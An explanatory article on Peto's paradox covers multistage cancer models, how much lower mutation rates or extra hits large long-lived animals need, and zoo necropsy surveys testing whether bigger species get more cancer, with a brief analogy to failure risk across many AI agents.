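# Peto's paradox and how cancer suppression scales with body size and lifespan

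## What Richard Peto noticed about cancer in mice and people

Peto's paradox is the observation that cancer risk rises far less with body size and lifespan across species than it would if every cell carried the same risk. It is named after Richard Peto, an English statistician and epidemiologist who compared mice with people in 1977. A person has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. Since a single cell can start a cancer, a person should have a far greater risk, but the two species have broadly similar lifetime risks.

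Caulin and Maley (2011), in *Peto's Paradox*, report that roughly 30% of both laboratory rodents and humans develop cancer by the end of life. Cancer kills 46% of wild mice raised in the protection of a laboratory, about 25% of people in the United States, about 20% of dogs and 18% of beluga whales. They conclude that cancer rates vary about twofold across animals (a little less than the spread in these four figures), while mammals alone vary in size by something like a millionfold. These numbers are rough, because a laboratory colony, a national population and a group of whales are not very comparable. But if every cell carried the same risk, the differences between species would be so large that even rough numbers are enough to rule them out.

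### From benzpyrene to the 1977 paper

Peto came to the comparison by asking why most human cancers become much more common with age. Old bodies may be worse at resisting cancer, for instance because the immune system weakens, or old people may have been exposed for longer to whatever causes cancer. In *Effect of the Age of Mice on the Incidence of Skin Cancer*, Lee and Peto (1970) painted a carcinogen (a cancer-causing substance) on the skin of two groups of mice that started treatment at different ages. They judged it more plausible that the carcinogen's effect accumulates than that old animals are especially vulnerable.

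Peto, Roe and colleagues (1975), in *Cancer and ageing in mice and men*, then ran a larger test on 950 mice. They applied benzpyrene, a carcinogen present in soot and tobacco smoke, to the animals' skin twice a week, starting at 10, 25, 40 or 55 weeks of age. These mice normally live two to three years, so the last group was well into middle age when treatment began. The rate of malignant skin tumours among the surviving mice climbed steeply with the length of exposure, but for a given length of exposure the starting age made no difference. If older skin were more vulnerable, the mice that started later should have developed tumours after fewer weeks of treatment. Tumours that had already formed also grew at the same speed in young and old animals. Peto and colleagues inferred that the rise of human cancer with age could be explained without any special effect of ageing, because a person's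 age is also how long they have been exposed to background causes of cancer.

Balmain (2022), in *Peto’s paradox revisited*, notes that all the mice in the experiment were female and that there was no untreated group to show how often tumours appear spontaneously, although older data suggest that they rarely do. The experiment also tested only one strong chemical on one tissue, which is very different from ordinary life.

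Still, the result makes the difference between species harder to understand. If cancer risk depends on time under exposure, the extra decades of human life should greatly increase our risk. A three-year-old child has lived as long as an old mouse and has far more cells at risk, but almost never has a carcinoma (a cancer of the tissues that line or cover the body, such as skin, gut and lung).

Peto brought body size into the argument in 1977, in his chapter *Epidemiology, multistage models, and short-term mutagenicity tests*. Frank (2016), in *The nature of cancer research*, describes the chapter as a collection of unsolved puzzles. One was the comparison of mice and people. Others were why the small intestine rarely gets cancer when the large intestine often does, and why lung cancer rates level off in people who stop smoking.

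Nunney (2012), in *The real war on cancer*, quotes Peto's passage on mice and people. Peto asked whether human stem cells, the long-lived cells that renew a tissue, could really be "1 billion or 1 trillion times more 'cancer proof'" than those of a mouse. The figures are so large because the risk of accumulating several mutations grows as a high power of time. Peto thought this difference implausible if human DNA resists mutation no better than mouse DNA does in the laboratory. He guessed that the explanation was "some concomitant of our evolved ability to grow big" and to live long.

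The guess is that cancer resistance is a side effect of growing large. Nunney, Maley and colleagues (2015) doubt this in *Peto's paradox and the promise of comparative oncology*, because a change that large looks like the result of natural selection against cancer. Nunney (2012) adds that a lucky side effect would not explain why the resistance offsets the added risk so closely.

Nunney named the problem after Peto, who did not think he deserved the credit. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, quotes Peto's remark from 2015 that "Doll's dilemma" or "Cairns' conundrum" would have been more appropriate. The epidemiologist Richard Doll had written on the age distribution of cancer in 1971, and the biologist John Cairns had asked in 1975 how the fast-renewing tissues of a long-lived animal, such as the lining of the gut, survive.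 According to Frank, Peto credited Cairns in the 1977 chapter with the main ideas about cell division and the layout of tissues.

### How a body cell becomes cancerous

A human cell copies about six billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, every time it divides, and it always makes some mistakes. Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017) begin with this fact in a later article also titled *Peto’s Paradox*. A DNA change that arises in a body cell during life is called a somatic mutation. The animal's offspring do not inherit it, but every cell descended from the mutated one does. Radiation and some chemicals cause more mutations. Most somatic mutations have little or no effect, but a few damage the controls on cell division.

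Damage to one of a cell's controls is rarely enough to make it cancerous. Biologists call each change the cell must acquire a "hit". In the multistage model, cancer appears when a single line of cells has collected a fixed number of hits. The original evidence for this model was the ages at which people get cancer. If cancer requires several rare hits in one line of cells, it will be very rare in youth and then increase much faster than in proportion to age. The more hits it requires, the steeper the increase.

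Nunney and colleagues recount how the estimates developed. Carl Nordling found in 1953 that cancer in men was consistent with about seven mutations. In 1954, Peter Armitage and Richard Doll estimated six or seven for cancers of the colon, rectum, stomach, oesophagus and pancreas. For lung, breast, prostate and some other cancers, the curve of cancer rates by age flattened in old age, which they attributed to environmental and hormonal influences. Alfred Knudson showed in 1971 that retinoblastoma, a rare eye cancer of small children, needs only two mutations. Current estimates range from about two to eight, depending on the tissue.

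Retinoblastoma follows two hits that disable both copies of *Rb*, a tumour suppressor gene. Tumour suppressor genes normally prevent cancer, for example by halting or killing damaged cells. A person inherits one copy of each from each parent, and usually both must fail before the protection is lost. A hit can also be a mutation in a proto-oncogene, a gene that promotes cell growth, and a mutation in one copy can be enough to drive division.

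The most studied tumour suppressor gene is TP53, which encodes the protein p53. When a cell's DNA is damaged, p53 can stop the cell from dividing while the DNA is repaired. If the damage is too great, p53 can trigger apoptosis, the controlled self-destruction of the cell, which eliminates the mutations with it. People born with one defective copy of TP53 have Li-Fraumeni syndrome, and Tollis and colleagues put their lifetime risk of cancer at about 90%.

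Damaged cells can also enter senescence, in which they stay alive but permanently stop dividing. Repeated division can lead to senescence too, because the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter each time a cell divides. An enzyme called telomerase can rebuild them, but most human body cells have little or none of it, so their telomeres eventually become too short for the cells to keep dividing. A growing cancer has to get around this limit, and most do so by making telomerase again.

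Caulin and Maley report that researchers must knock out both the *Rb* and p53 pathways to make human fibroblasts (connective tissue cells) divide indefinitely in a dish, but only the p53 pathway in mouse cells. Human cells therefore have an extra barrier to unlimited division, though cells in a dish are only a partial guide to what happens in a body.

Nunney divides all such defences into two kinds. *Suppression* stops cancer cells from arising and covers tumour suppressor genes, accurate DNA copying and DNA repair. *Policing* removes or contains cancer cells that already exist, mainly through the immune system.

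The layout of tissues complicates the simple picture of cancer risk as cells multiplied by time. Frank explains that most divisions in a constantly renewing tissue take place in short-lived lines of cells, and their mutations disappear when the cells die. The lasting risk comes mainly from the stem cells, which divide less often. Body size is therefore only a stand-in for the number of stem cells and how often they divide.

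The other complication is that mutations alone may not be enough to cause cancer. Balmain describes experiments from the 1940s in which researchers treated mouse skin once with a low dose of a carcinogen and then repeatedly with an irritant. Tumours appeared only if the irritant came after the carcinogen. Later work showed that the mutated cells could stay dormant in the skin for up to a year and still form tumours once the irritant was applied. More recently, sequencing has found that cancer-associated mutations are widespread in healthy human tissue. Balmain argues from this that cancer may be limited mainly by the conditions that allow a mutated cell to multiply, and points out that models with only two stages can also fit the human age data. If that is right, some of a large animal's protection might come from tissue that keeps mutated cells dormant, which counting mutations alone would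 miss.

### What the studies count

Comparisons between species depend on what researchers count as a case. Neoplasia is any abnormal growth of cells, including benign growths such as an ordinary fatty lump under the skin. Only malignancies, which are tumours that invade other tissue or can spread, are cancer in the strict sense. A study that counts neoplasia will therefore report higher figures than one that counts only malignancies in the same animals.

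A cancer rate can also mean prevalence, mortality or incidence. Suppose vets examine 100 zoo antelopes after death, find cancer in eight, and decide that it killed five. Prevalence, the share of examined animals with cancer, is 8%. Mortality, here the share of deaths due to cancer, is 5%. Incidence is the rate at which new cases appear among living animals over time. The vets cannot work it out from these 100 bodies alone, because they do not know when each tumour began or how many animals were alive and free of cancer at the time. In people, prevalence can be much higher than the share with a known cancer. *The need for evolutionary theory in cancer research* notes that autopsies have often found malignant cancer in people who were never diagnosed with it.

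Another problem with lifetime risk, as Wensink (2016) explains in *Size, longevity and cancer*, is that it depends on everything else that kills the animal. A mouse that an owl eats at six months has had little time to get cancer, however prone its cells are to it. The same mouse kept safe in a laboratory would have a higher risk without any change in its biology. Peto's 1977 remark was about wild mice, so it is not quite comparable to the finding that 46% of laboratory-raised mice die of cancer.

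### Two readings of the paradox

Later authors have used the name for two different claims. The first is that a species' size or lifespan has *no relation* to its cancer risk. Nunney and colleagues define the paradox as the lack of a statistical relationship. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) also use this definition, and they titled their paper *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* because they found that larger species do have more cancer. Other researchers dispute this finding. The second claim is that large, long-lived species have *far less cancer than their cell numbers predict*. Noble, Kaltz and Hochberg, in *Peto's paradox and human cancers*, define the paradox as the lack of the "expected trend", which leaves room for a weaker trend.

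Cancer risk can rise with body size and still fall far short of the prediction, as it would if a species 1,000 times heavier than another had only twice the cancer. *Resolving Peto's paradox* illustrates how large the predicted increase is with a model in which, without added protection, a 1% lifetime risk in a mouse becomes 100% at the size and lifespan of a human.

Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, argues on these grounds that only a dramatic rise in cancer with body mass would refute Peto, not a small one. Simons concedes that nobody knows the exact shape of the curve that equal risk per cell would produce, so "far less than predicted" always depends on some model of how cancer starts. Lynch similarly separates a "strict" reading, which the results of Butler and colleagues contradict, from a "relaxed" one, which they do not. Peto wrote that the probabilities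 in mice and men are "not vastly different", which rules out a thousandfold or billionfold gap but is compatible with a modest one.

Wensink objects to the word "paradox" on either reading. On this view, animals could only become large and long-lived because their bodies resist cancer, so their resistance should surprise nobody. This seems right. Caulin and Maley remark that if blue whales had 1,000 times as much cancer as people, they would probably die before breeding. But the objection leaves open how much protection such an animal needs and what provides it.

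The same kind of question comes up with AI. Companies now run large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Many of these agents are running copies of the same AI model, and one failure among them may be enough to do harm, much as one cell is enough to start a cancer. If the risk per agent stays the same while the number of agents grows, the chance of at least one harmful failure goes up.

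## How much extra protection a large, long-lived body needs

The claim that large animals get far less cancer than their size predicts depends on how accurate the prediction is. The number of steps it takes for a healthy cell to become cancerous affects both how much more cancer a person should get than a mouse and how much protection would cancel the difference.

### If one event were enough

Suppose that a single event can turn a cell cancerous, and that every cell has the same small chance, p, of suffering it during the animal's life. The animal stays free of cancer only if all of its C cells do. One cell stays healthy with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^C, so the animal's risk of at least one cancer is

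1 − (1 − p)^C

Simons illustrates this formula with a p of one in a million. An animal with 10,000 cells then has a 1% risk, and one with 100,000 cells has a 9.5% risk. The risk is 63% at a million cells and 95% at three million, which Simons rounds up to all individuals. Even a mouse has billions of cells, so p must be far smaller than one in a million in any mammal.

While an animal's risk of cancer is small, it is roughly C × p, the number of cells times the chance that any one cell starts a cancer. Twice as many cells then means twice the risk. As the risk approaches 100% it levels off, but the expected number of cancers per animal, which is C × p, keeps rising in proportion to the number of cells. The expected number is therefore more useful for comparing animals. If 1% of mice got cancer, an animal with the same p and 1,000 times as many cells would get about ten cancers on average,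 and only about one such animal in 23,000 would avoid cancer. To bring its risk back down to 1%, p would have to be 1,000 times lower.

### If several hits are needed

The multistage model replaces the single event with several hits. Let u be the yearly rate at which a line of cells acquires any particular hit, and let t be the animal's lifespan in years. If ut is small, it is roughly the chance that the line has acquired that hit by the end of the animal's life. (The exact chance is 1 − e^(−ut), which never exceeds 1.) Cancer needs m different hits in the same line. If the hits are independent, the chance of collecting all of them is (ut)^m. An animal with N lines of cells at risk therefore has a lifetime risk of about

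N(ut)^m

as long as the result is small. Doubling the number of cells doubles the risk. Doubling the lifespan multiplies it by 2^m, which is 64 if cancer needs six hits.

The evidence for a high power of age comes from death records. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, plotted death rates from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales against age, from 25 to 74, using logarithmic scales for both. If lifetime risk grows as t^m, the rate of new cases at a given age grows as t^(m − 1), and the plot should be a straight line with a slope of m − 1. The slopes for cancers of the digestive tract and pancreas ran from 4.97 to 6.48, which led to the estimate of six or seven hits. Armitage and Doll also assumed that the hits happen in a fixed order. This divides the risk by a constant (720 for six hits) but does not change how risk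 depends on the number of cells or age.

They cautioned that fewer hits would produce the same slope if one of the rates increased with age, and that death rates from some other diseases, such as coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer, rise similarly with age.

Calabrese and Shibata (2010) applied the formula to the human colon in *A simple algebraic cancer equation*. The colon's lining has about 15 million tiny pits called crypts, and they assumed eight stem cells in each, or 120 million in all. Each stem cell divides every four days and has a 3-in-a-million chance of acquiring any particular hit at each division. By age 90, a line of stem cells has divided about 8,200 times and has a 2.4% chance of carrying a given hit. The chance that it carries all six hits needed for cancer is about 2 in 10 billion, so with 120 million lines the risk of cancer is 2.5%. The recorded lifetime risk in the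 United States is 5.3%. Calabrese and Shibata chose the number of hits and stem cells to fit American cancer statistics, so this comparison is not an independent test of the model. Five hits and 40 stem cells per crypt also fit, with a lower mutation rate.

### From a mouse to a person

A person has 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives 30 times as long. If cancer takes six hits and cells acquire them at the same rate in both species, a person would be expected to get 1,000 × 30^6, or about 700 billion, times as many cancers as a mouse. This is within Peto's range of a billion to a trillion. Most of the increase comes from lifespan, since 30^6 alone is 729 million.

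Human cells need to acquire hits only about 95 times more slowly than mouse cells to cancel the 700-billion-fold gap, because the formula raises u to the sixth power as well, and the sixth root of 7 × 10^11 is about 95. If hits arrive 30 times more slowly, a person's cells collect as many in 90 years as a mouse's do in three, so a factor of 30 makes up for the longer life. The larger body needs only a further factor of 3.2, the sixth root of 1,000. For any two species, the required cut in u is the ratio of their lifespans multiplied by the m-th root of the ratio of their cell numbers.

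| Hits needed (m) | Expected cancers, person relative to mouse | Cut in u that cancels the gap | Part due to lifespan | Part due to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000-fold | 30 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 27 million | 300-fold | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 730 billion | 95-fold | 30 | 3.2 |

The more hits (m) cancer requires, the bigger the gap, but the smaller the cut in mutation rate (u) needed to close it. Peto's "1 billion or 1 trillion times" therefore seems much less plausible than the change in mutation rate that would produce it. Current estimates of m range from roughly two to eight, and over that range the required cut falls from about 950-fold to about 70-fold.

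A species could also keep the same mutation rate u but require an extra hit for cancer. Each extra hit multiplies the risk by ut, the share of cell lines that carry any particular hit by the end of life, so it protects more when hits are rarer. With Calabrese and Shibata's numbers, the share is 2.4%, and a seventh hit would cut the risk about 41-fold. Hits are far rarer in the colorectal model in *Mathematical models of tissue stem and transit target cell divisions*, where the lifetime risk falls from 60% with two hits to about 5 in 100,000 with three and 3 in a billion with four.

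Using the same colon numbers, a mouse with a thousandth as many colon stem cells as a person, a three-year life, and human mutation and division rates would essentially never get colorectal cancer if its cells needed six hits. Its risk would be about 0.007% with three hits and 8% with two. A mouse that needs two or three hits could therefore have a similar risk to a person who needs six, even with the same mutation rate.

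Some human evidence suggests that a single hit matters this much. People with familial adenomatous polyposis inherit a defect in one copy of the tumour suppressor gene *APC*, so all their cells start with one hit, and they get colorectal cancer much younger than other people. Calabrese and Shibata modelled this by lowering the number of hits required from six to five, which raised the risk by age 90 from 2.5% to 64%. Doubling the number of stem cells per crypt moved the modelled cancers to still younger ages.

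### An elephant and a hyrax

The rock hyrax, a mammal of about 3.6 kg, is one of the elephant's closest living relatives. Lynch compares the two with the formula K ≈ Dt^6, where K is the cancer risk a species would have without extra protection, D is its maximum body mass and t is its maximum lifespan. This is the multistage formula for six hits, using body mass in place of the number of cells and assuming the same mutation rate in both species. Lynch puts the prevalence of cancer at about 4.5% in both.

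An elephant weighs 4,800 kg, 1,333 times as much as a hyrax, and lives about 3.2 times as long. If cancer risk rises in proportion to body mass and to the sixth power of lifespan, the difference in lifespan multiplies the elephant's risk by about 1,000, and its total risk should be about 1.3 million times the hyrax's. Lynch's article gives 13.37 million, but it swaps the factors for size and lifespan and has 13,333 instead of 1,333.

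An elephant is larger than a hyrax by about the same factor as a person is larger than a mouse. The gap in expected cancers is some 500,000 times smaller for the elephant and hyrax, because an elephant lives only about three times as long as a hyrax, while a person lives thirty times as long as a mouse. Cutting the mutation rate u about tenfold would cancel the gap between elephant and hyrax.

### Whales

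Caulin, Graham and colleagues (2015), in *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling*, scaled Calabrese and Shibata's model of the colon up to a blue whale by multiplying the number of crypts by 1,000 and leaving everything else unchanged, including the 90-year lifespan. In the model, more than half of the whales had colorectal cancer by age 50 and all of them by age 80. This cannot be right, since blue whales can live for over 100 years.

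Caulin and colleagues then looked for changes that would lower the whale's risk to the human level. A 3.2-fold lower mutation rate was enough. So was having stem cells divide every 13 days instead of every four, because hits then arrive about three times more slowly. Requiring two extra hits lowered the whale's risk to 1.5%. Reducing the number of stem cells did much less, because risk is only proportional to that number. Even with a single stem cell in each crypt, 96% of the whales would have had colorectal cancer.

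A second model lets lines of stem cells die out at random, which removes their mutations. This lowers all the cancer risks, to 0.4% for a person and just over 25% for a whale. Requiring one extra hit for cancer, or lowering the mutation rate 2.3-fold, then brings the whale's risk down to the person's.

Caulin and colleagues conclude that such changes are well within biological limits. They cite measurements showing that human cells mutate 3.6 times less per division than mouse cells, which they call remarkably close to what the model requires. But their model gives every species the same 90-year lifespan, so the 3.2-fold figure accounts only for size. A mouse lives a few years, and including lifespan raises the required cut to about 95-fold. If mouse stem cells divide four times as often as human ones, the lower mutation rate and slower division in humans together provide about a 14-fold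 cut. That leaves a further sevenfold cut, equivalent to about three extra hits.

Wensink disputes the 3.2-fold figure for another reason, calling it an artefact of the chosen parameters. Wensink argues that every animal would eventually get cancer if nothing else killed it, so the better measure is how long it lives before getting cancer. Halving the mutation rate doubles this cancer-free lifespan. The 3.2-fold figure does depend on the choice of six hits, but Wensink's own results roughly agree with it. In an example with five hits, having ten times as many cells at risk shortens the cancer-free lifespan to 62% of its original length. A thousandfold larger body is three such steps, which would shorten it to about a quarter, and a mutation rate about four times lower would restore it. The formula also gives a factor of four for five hits.

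Wensink adds that requiring an extra hit delays cancer more in a larger body. In one comparison, the number of hits required rises from six to eight while the number of cells at risk grows tenfold. An animal that starts with 10 billion such cells more than doubles its cancer-free lifespan, but one that starts with 100 cells ends up with a shorter cancer-free lifespan than before. The first cancer comes earlier in a larger body, when any given hit is still rare, so requiring another one causes a longer delay.

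The requirements look much stricter in *Resolving Peto's paradox*, in which Nunney starts from a mouse and accounts for lifespan as well as size. The model mouse weighs 20 g and lives two years, the person weighs 60 kg and lives 80 years, and the blue whale weighs 150 tonnes and lives 90 years. In this model, the mouse's 1% lifetime risk becomes 100% in a person, and also in the whale for each of the three cancers Nunney examined. Nunney then calculated how much lower the mutation rate would have to be, or how many more hits a cell would need to become cancerous, to return the risk to 1%.

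| Cancer (hits needed in the mouse) | Person: cut in mutation rate | Person: extra hits | Whale: cut in mutation rate | Whale: extra hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal (3) | 578-fold | 11.4 | 8,820-fold | 17.4 |
| Liver (2) | 2,180-fold | 3.5 | 123,000-fold | 5.5 |
| Oesophageal (2) | 2,200-fold | 6.1 | 124,000-fold | 9.8 |

The cuts in mutation rate follow the same rule as before. A person in this model has 3,000 times as many cells as the mouse and lives 40 times as long, so with three hits the cut is 40 times the cube root of 3,000, or 577-fold. These cuts are larger than Caulin and colleagues' figure because they include lifespan and because Nunney assumed only two or three hits in the mouse. With six hits, the cut from mouse to person would be about 150-fold.

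Colorectal cancer needs as many as 11 extra hits because hits are common in this version of the model. By age 80, about a fifth of the colon's stem cell lines would carry a given hit, so requiring one more hit cuts the risk only about fivefold. With Calabrese and Shibata's lower mutation rate, at most four extra hits would be enough. The number of extra hits a large animal needs is even less certain than the cut in mutation rate, because it depends on the absolute mutation rate as well as on the ratios between species.

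Nunney also estimated that if the immune system were the only protection, it would have to destroy all but about 7 in a billion of the colorectal cancer cells that arise in a person, even if a mouse's immune system destroyed none. If people depended on this, suppressing the immune system should cause an enormous rise in cancer. But organ transplant recipients, who take drugs that suppress it, get only about 1.7 times the usual number of cancers of the kinds unrelated to infection.

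Nunney concludes that the most plausible solution is that large, long-lived animals need more mutations, or "hits", to start a cancer, because measured mutation rates in mice and people differ only about threefold. The argument against lower mutation rates is weaker if cancer needs more hits than the model assumes, or if large animals' cells also divide less often.

### What the formula assumes

Some of the formula's errors do not affect comparisons between species. If it overstates every species' risk tenfold, the ratio of a whale's risk to a mouse's is still right. The most important assumptions are those that might hold for small animals but fail for large ones, or the reverse.

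One assumption is that stem cells make up the same share of all cells in every species. Estimates for the colon give this some support. Caulin and colleagues estimate from the colon's length and width that a mouse has about 30,000 crypts and a person has 500 times as many, which is close to the thousandfold difference in body size. But they assumed that crypts are equally dense in both species, and they had no estimate for whales.

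The share of cells that are stem cells might also change with body size. De and Vibishan (2026), in *A mechanistic interpretation of patterns in mutation risk across biological scales*, simulated a tissue that grows from one stem cell to a target size. At each division, the daughter cells can remain stem cells or move a stage closer to specialised cells that no longer divide. Larger tissues accumulated more mutations only under some settings, and faster specialisation led to more mutations. Earlier work that De and Vibishan built on had predicted that large animals evolve slower specialisation and larger pools of stem cells, which would raise N by more than body size suggests. The simulation stops when the tissue reaches full size, so it does not cover the decades of renewal that follow.

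The required cut in u is not very sensitive to N. If stem cells made up a tenfold larger share of a whale's body than of a person's, the cut for size at six hits would rise from 3.2-fold to 4.6-fold, and if they made up a tenfold smaller share, it would fall to 2.2-fold. Stem cells may not be the only cells that matter. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* points out that faulty DNA repair can cause mutations between divisions, so cells that no longer divide are also at risk.

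The formula also assumes that hits are independent, and some probably are not. A mutation that disables DNA repair makes every later mutation more likely. If this happened early in life in Calabrese and Shibata's colon model, and later hits then arrived ten times as fast, an extra hit would cut the risk in that cell line only about fivefold instead of 41-fold.

A more serious omission is clonal expansion, in which a mutated cell multiplies into a patch of cells with the same mutations. The next hit can then occur in any of those cells. Nunney suggests allowing for this by raising the mutation rate. If one cell becomes 100, each later hit is about 100 times as likely. In the colon model, a patch of 100 cells that formed early in life would almost certainly acquire the next hit by age 90, so requiring one more hit would give hardly any protection.

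The value of an extra hit therefore depends on how well a tissue stops mutated cells from spreading. Crypts help by keeping small groups of stem cells apart. If large animals contain mutated cells better than small ones do, or keep them dormant in the way Balmain describes, they could be well protected without a lower mutation rate or extra hits.

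## Zoo autopsies and whether larger species get more cancer

If large animals had no extra protection, the cancer records of a few dozen species should be enough to show it. Nearly all such records come from zoos, because wild animals usually decay or get eaten before anyone can examine them. Zoos recover most bodies, often know the animal's age, and routinely have vets perform a necropsy (an animal autopsy).

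Even so, absolute rates differ greatly between surveys. In 1977, Effron, Griner and Benirschke published one of the first large surveys of zoo animals. According to *The duality of microchimerism and cancer in parous women*, they found neoplasia in 2.75% of mammals, 1.89% of birds and 2.19% of reptiles. A recent survey by Compton and colleagues found an average of 15.28% across mammal species. Zoo mammals are unlikely to have become more than five times as prone to tumours, so much of the gap probably comes from which species the surveys included and how closely pathologists looked. It is therefore safer to compare species within one survey than to compare rates from different surveys.

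### Early surveys found no effect of size

Abegglen and colleagues (2015) compared 36 mammal species using 832 necropsies, an average of 23 per species. Lynch reports that they found no correlation between cancer mortality and either body size or lifespan. In *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals*, Boddy, Abegglen and colleagues (2020) examined 852 necropsies of 37 mammal species from San Diego and found malignancies in 83 animals. Among the 29 species with at least ten necropsies, prevalence ranged from 0 to 54%.

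Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used a much larger dataset of 110,148 adult mammals from 191 species. The records came from Species360, a non-profit that pools data from more than 1,200 zoos, and included post-mortem findings for 11,840 of the animals. Vincze and colleagues counted a cancer only if the vet thought it had contributed to the animal's death, so they measured cancer mortality rather than prevalence. They calculated mortality both as the share of examined animals that died of cancer and with a method that accounts for animals still alive, whose cause of death is not yet known. The two measures agreed closely.

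Cancer killed none of the examined animals in 47 species and more than 10% in 41 others. The highest share was 57%, in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Among species with some cancer deaths, the fitted risk fell slightly with size, from 3.82% for a 1 kg mammal to 2.86% for one of 1,024 kg. This decline could easily be due to chance, and body mass explained less than 1% of the variation between species. If the risk per cell were the same in both animals, the larger one would have had about 40 cancers on average.

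Longer-lived species did have somewhat more cancer deaths, although this trend could also be due to chance. The fitted risk rose from 0.89% in species that live an average of one year after reaching adulthood to 3.72% in those that live 32 years after. That is a fourfold rise, whereas the multistage formula with six hits predicts about a billionfold.

Diet had a clearer effect than size. Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs and bears, had significantly more cancer deaths than primates or Artiodactyla, the order that includes deer, antelope and cattle. Zoos give many female carnivores hormonal contraceptives, which raise the risk of some cancers, so Vincze and colleagues checked whether these could be the cause. But females died of cancer no more often than males. When they compared species by what they eat in the wild, mammals that often eat other mammals had significantly higher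 cancer mortality than those that rarely or never do. Eating invertebrates, fish, reptiles or birds made no detectable difference.

One possible explanation is that carnivores catch cancer-causing viruses from raw meat, since viruses jump more easily between closely related species. Pollutants that build up along the food chain seem a less likely cause, because eating fish or birds should then raise the risk too, though few species in the sample live mainly on these. Low-fibre diets, a lack of exercise in captivity and less varied gut microbes are other possible causes. Vincze and colleagues advise caution about the whole finding. The analysis left out every species with no cancer deaths.

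### Why the statistics matter

Related species are not independent pieces of evidence. In Lynch's example, four species all have little cancer because their common ancestor evolved a defence against it, so they should count as one observation, not four. Close relatives had similar cancer mortality in the data of Vincze and colleagues. Phylogenetic regression accounts for this by using the species' family tree to estimate how similar they should be. Abegglen and colleagues used an ordinary logistic regression, which treats every species as independent.

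Percentages also hide how many animals the vets examined. One cancer in 20 animals and ten cancers in 200 are both 5%, but the first is compatible with a true prevalence from about 0.1% to 25%, and the second with roughly 2% to 9%. Standard phylogenetic regression also assumes that species scatter around the trend in a bell curve, but cancer prevalence does not, because most species have low values and none can fall below zero. Giving more weight to species with more necropsies is only a partial remedy. Modelling the numbers of animals with and without cancer, instead of percentages, avoids both problems.

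Many species also have no recorded cancers, which is often weak evidence that their cancer rate is low. If the true prevalence in a species is 5%, there is a 36% chance of finding no cancer in 20 bodies and a 13% chance of finding none in 40. Vincze and colleagues included species with as few as 20 records, and half of their species had about 40 or fewer. Every species with more than 82 records had at least one cancer death, except the blackbuck, an Indian antelope with 196 records, and the Patagonian mara, a large South American rodent with 213. To account for species with no cancer deaths, they first modelled whether a species had any, then modelled the rate only among species that did.

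Bulls and colleagues, in a preprint first posted in 2022, used a method for count data that accounts for shared ancestry. Lynch reports that they compiled 9,631 necropsies from 1,060 species of tetrapods (amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals). Cancer increased with body mass and lifespan in amphibians but not in the other groups. This survey covers by far the most species, but it averages only about nine bodies per species. If the true prevalence in a species were 5%, a sample of nine would include no cancer cases 63% of the time.

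### Surveys that found more cancer in larger species

Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, collected 16,049 necropsy records for 292 tetrapod species, with at least 20 records per species, from 99 zoos, aquariums and similar institutions. Unlike Vincze and colleagues, they counted any tumour present at death, whether or not it had killed the animal, and they accepted only tumours that pathologists had confirmed under a microscope. They also separated benign from malignant tumours. On average, 9.8% of the animals in a mammal species had a malignancy, compared with 4.3% in a bird or reptile species.

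The prevalence of neoplasia rose by 2.1 percentage points for every tenfold increase in body mass. The prevalence of malignancy rose by only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). This rise became significant only when Compton and colleagues also accounted for the length of pregnancy, a result they confirm in the journal version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025). Species with longer pregnancies had less cancer, and larger species tend to have longer pregnancies, so the two effects partly mask each other. In the preprint, the adjustment barely changed the slope for malignancy, from 0.65 to 0.68 points, but lowered the p-value to 0.0008.

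Whether to adjust for pregnancy length depends on the question. Compton and colleagues suggest that species with unusually long pregnancies invest more in controlling how their cells multiply. If so, long pregnancies may be part of how large animals avoid cancer, and adjusting for them removes some of the protection the analysis is meant to detect. The unadjusted slope is more relevant to whether large species get more cancer.

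The data for each species are limited. *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*, a summary from the journal's publisher, AACR, gives a median malignancy prevalence of 3.2% across the species. The median number of necropsies per species was 35, so a typical species contributed about one cancer.

*Life history traits and cancer prevalence in birds* (Kapsetaki and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,729 necropsies of 108 bird species, most of which also appear in the larger survey. An earlier version, *Life history and cancer in birds*, found no significant link between body mass and either neoplasia or malignancy across the 100 species with known mass. Birds had less cancer than mammals, with an average malignancy prevalence of 2.3%.

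Butler and colleagues then reanalysed 263 species from Compton and colleagues' survey: 90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians. They modelled the number of tumours in each species with a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, and included the number of necropsies as a predictor. Larger species had significantly more malignancies in both models, one for birds and mammals and the other for amphibians and reptiles.

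In birds and mammals, the slope for malignancy was 0.126, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.221. The model uses logarithms, so the expected number of malignancies in a given number of necropsies rises as body mass to the power 0.126. A species ten times heavier than another would have 34% more malignancies, and one 1,000 times heavier would have 2.4 times as many, with a range of 1.2 to 4.6 times across the interval. If every cell had the same cancer risk, the power would be 1 as long as cancer was rare, and a species 1,000 times heavier would have 1,000 times as many malignancies, even before allowing for the longer lives of large animals.

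For amphibians and reptiles, Butler and colleagues used body length instead of mass and found a slope of 0.403. Since mass grows roughly as the cube of length, this corresponds to a power of about 0.13 for mass, almost the same as in birds and mammals.

Lifespan had no significant effect on malignancy in any group. In the 128 birds and mammals with lifespan data, the estimated exponent for lifespan was slightly negative, with an upper 95% limit of 0.34. The multistage formula with six hits predicts an exponent of six. The prediction fails by more here than it does for size, though Butler and colleagues caution that they need more lifespan data.

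Butler and colleagues also removed 11 species that lay unusually far from the trend, including the ferret, the African pygmy hedgehog, the budgerigar and the brown rat. Leaving out small animals with many tumours would tend to steepen the trend, but they report qualitatively similar results with all 11 included.

### A reanalysis of seven datasets

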